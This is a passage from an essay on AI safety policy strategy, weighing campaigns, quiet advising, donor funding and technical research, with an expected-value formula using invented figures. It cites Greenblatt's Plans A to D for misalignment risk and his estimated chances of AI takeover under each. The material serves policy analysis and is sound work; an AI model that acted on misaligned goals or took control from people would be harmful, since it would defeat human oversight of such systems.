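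Some campaigners took SB 1047 as proof that moderation does not work. They argued that companies had fought the bill even though it was fairly mild, so advocates should build a mass movement that politicians cannot ignore. SB 53 weakens this argument, since it was milder still and became law with the support of a leading developer. Mass campaigns also need allies such as unions and churches, whose members usually have other reasons to dislike AI. This again raises Leicht's question of who would defend a frontier safety clause in the final negotiations.

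Quiet work with officials needs no public support. An adviser helps with whatever an official is dealing with that month, earns trust and later raises the larger risks. This can be efficient where a handful of people make the decisions, as in the French executive or at international meetings. But the adviser loses access when the official leaves, as happened when Sunak lost office. An adviser who depends on an official's goodwill also has a reason to avoid subjects the official doesn't want to discuss. Outsiders rarely see this work, so they cannot correct mistakes or tell whose advice made a difference.

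*The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, published after the Hugging Face break-in, suggests concentrating on the next president, who could slow AI development without waiting for Congress. It also argues that the government's past inaction is weak evidence about the future, because AI posed almost no danger until recently. When Anthropic's Mythos model appeared able to find serious software flaws, officials intervened quickly. Public opinion can also change within weeks, as it did just before the COVID lockdowns.

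Commenters on the post were sceptical. One pointed to polling that did not list AI among voters' main issues, and argued that politicians learn to ignore groups that each believe their own cause matters most. The author accepted that AI was not yet important to many voters and recast the plan as preparation in case that changed. A concerned president would also have to rely mainly on orders that a successor could revoke. This matters less if the critical period falls within one presidential term, because the orders would need to last only a few years.

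Leicht's latest advice, in July 2026, concerned employees of AI companies, who were about to become rich as their employers went public. Many would want to spend on AI policy, and Leicht feared that they would give all the money to the few existing safety groups and so commit the whole field to one strategy. He wanted them to fund a variety of organisations, including some acceptable to national-security conservatives and others to left-wing populists. Opponents would find it harder to attack a cause with supporters in every camp than a single cluster of donors. The case for concentrating the money is that Democrats will probably write any new rules and cannot win without labour and child-safety groups, so donors should back the coalition that includes them. Leicht replied that once politicians have a message that works, further spending achieves much less.

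### Was there a return to technical research?

No prominent strategist seems to have announced a return to technical research because of the reversals. A framework that supports such a move comes from Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. He sorted plans against misaligned AI by how much political will they require:

| Plan | Who acts | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
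| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading AI company that uses its lead over rivals | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Little or none |

After the events of 2025, it was reasonable to expect nothing better than Plan D in the United States. A strategist who expects this should want methods that need few resources and that a few employees under pressure could apply to a model. Developing them is technical work that requires no votes.

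But the same framework shows how much political will could matter. Greenblatt tentatively put the chance of AI taking over at about 45 per cent under Plan D and about 7 per cent under Plan A, though he later said he thought the reduction would be significantly smaller. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that in 2026 Greenblatt and the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, published a positive vision that they also called Plan A. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which does technical safety research, so at least one leading technical researcher was giving more attention to what governments could do.

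### A way to compare the two kinds of work

A simple formula helps to show where these strategists disagree:

value of policy work = added chance of adoption × risk reduction × persistence

Suppose that a small team can spend a year working for an executive order. All the figures here are invented. The team raises the chance of the order by 2 percentage points, and the order would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points if it were in force when needed. The chance that it will still be in force is 0.3:

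0.02 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0003, or 0.03%

A statute with the same content might have a persistence of 0.9:

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0009, or 0.09%

The same increase in the chance of success is worth three times as much for the statute as for the executive order. The team should therefore prefer the statute whenever its work would raise the statute's chances by more than a third as much as it would raise the order's, which here means by more than about 0.67 percentage points. Executive orders are easier to get, but a team that chooses one for that reason needs to believe its work would raise the order's chances by more than three times as much as the statute's.

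Technical research needs a slightly different formula. A new method does not expire when a president leaves office, but it helps only if developers use it:

value of technical work = chance of a useful result × risk reduction × chance of use

With the same first two figures and an even chance that developers adopt the method, the result is 0.05%. The comparison then depends on the political situation:

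| Use of the team's year | Added chance | Risk reduction | Persistence or use | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 2% | 5% | 0.3 | 0.03% |
| Technical method | 2% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.05% |
| Statute, during a policy window | 2% | 5% | 0.9 | 0.09% |
| Statute, in a deadlocked Congress | 0.5% | 5% | 0.9 | 0.02% |

On these figures, research is always better than working for an executive order, and it is better than working for a statute in a deadlocked year. Working for a statute becomes the better choice once the team can raise the statute's chance of passing by more than about 1.1 percentage points. Someone who shares MIRI's view of alignment research would put the chance of a useful result far below 2 per cent, and policy work would then usually be the better choice.

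Most of the disputes among strategists are about numbers that this formula takes for granted. Leicht's warning about opposition amounts to a hidden cost. If campaigning for the order made a later statute just 1 percentage point less likely, the loss would be

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.00045, or 0.045%

which is more than the order was worth. If the opposition would have formed anyway, the loss is zero. Anyone who supports a preemption deal has to subtract the protection that state laws would have given. A federal law that lowers risk by 5 points but displaces state laws worth 3 is worth only the remaining 2.

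Bold demands look better when the possible gain is large. Greenblatt's original estimates put the difference between Plans D and A at 38 percentage points. A campaign that added just one chance in a thousand of getting from one to the other would be worth

0.001 × 0.38 = 0.00038, or 0.038%

That is more than the executive order, though it would be half as much if the true difference were half as large. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance, and if the chance were one in ten thousand, the campaign would be a poor use of the year.

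The two kinds of work also affect each other's value. If a statute requiring developers to use the new method raised the chance of use from 0.5 to 0.9, the research would be worth 0.09% instead of 0.05%. If employees of AI companies give as much to policy groups as Leicht expects, each further donation will probably add less to a bill's chances, and a donor without strong political connections may do more good by funding research.

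### Reacting too strongly

The formula also shows how easily a strategist can overreact to a setback. If a strategist had put the persistence of Biden's order at 0.6 before 2025, the work would have been worth 0.06%. After the revocation, the strategist might reasonably halve the persistence, which lowers the value to 0.03%. A discouraged strategist might also halve the added chance of adoption and arrive at 0.015%. That second cut goes too far, because the revocation was evidence that orders do not last, not that they are hard to get. In June 2026 Trump himself signed one on testing frontier models.

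Trump's election made new safety measures less likely for a time, but strategists already knew that in November 2024. Anyone who had taken seriously his party's promise to repeal the order learned almost nothing new when he revoked it.

One government's reversal is also weak evidence about what others will do. In the year that Trump revoked the order, the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, California passed SB 53, and Britain's institute kept its funding. The reversal had some effect elsewhere, because American officials lobbied the European Commission and federal pressure probably hastened Colorado's retreat. A strategist in Brussels or Sacramento therefore had reason to lower their estimates a little in early 2025, but one who gave up on policy work because of Washington would have left just before it produced binding rules.

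Strategists can misread good news in the same way. The break-ins and the midterms raised the chance that Congress will pass a statute in 2027, but they don't affect how long the White House accord will last. A team that spent the next year perfecting its voluntary controls would be working on the least durable instrument available while the chance of a statute was at its highest in years.
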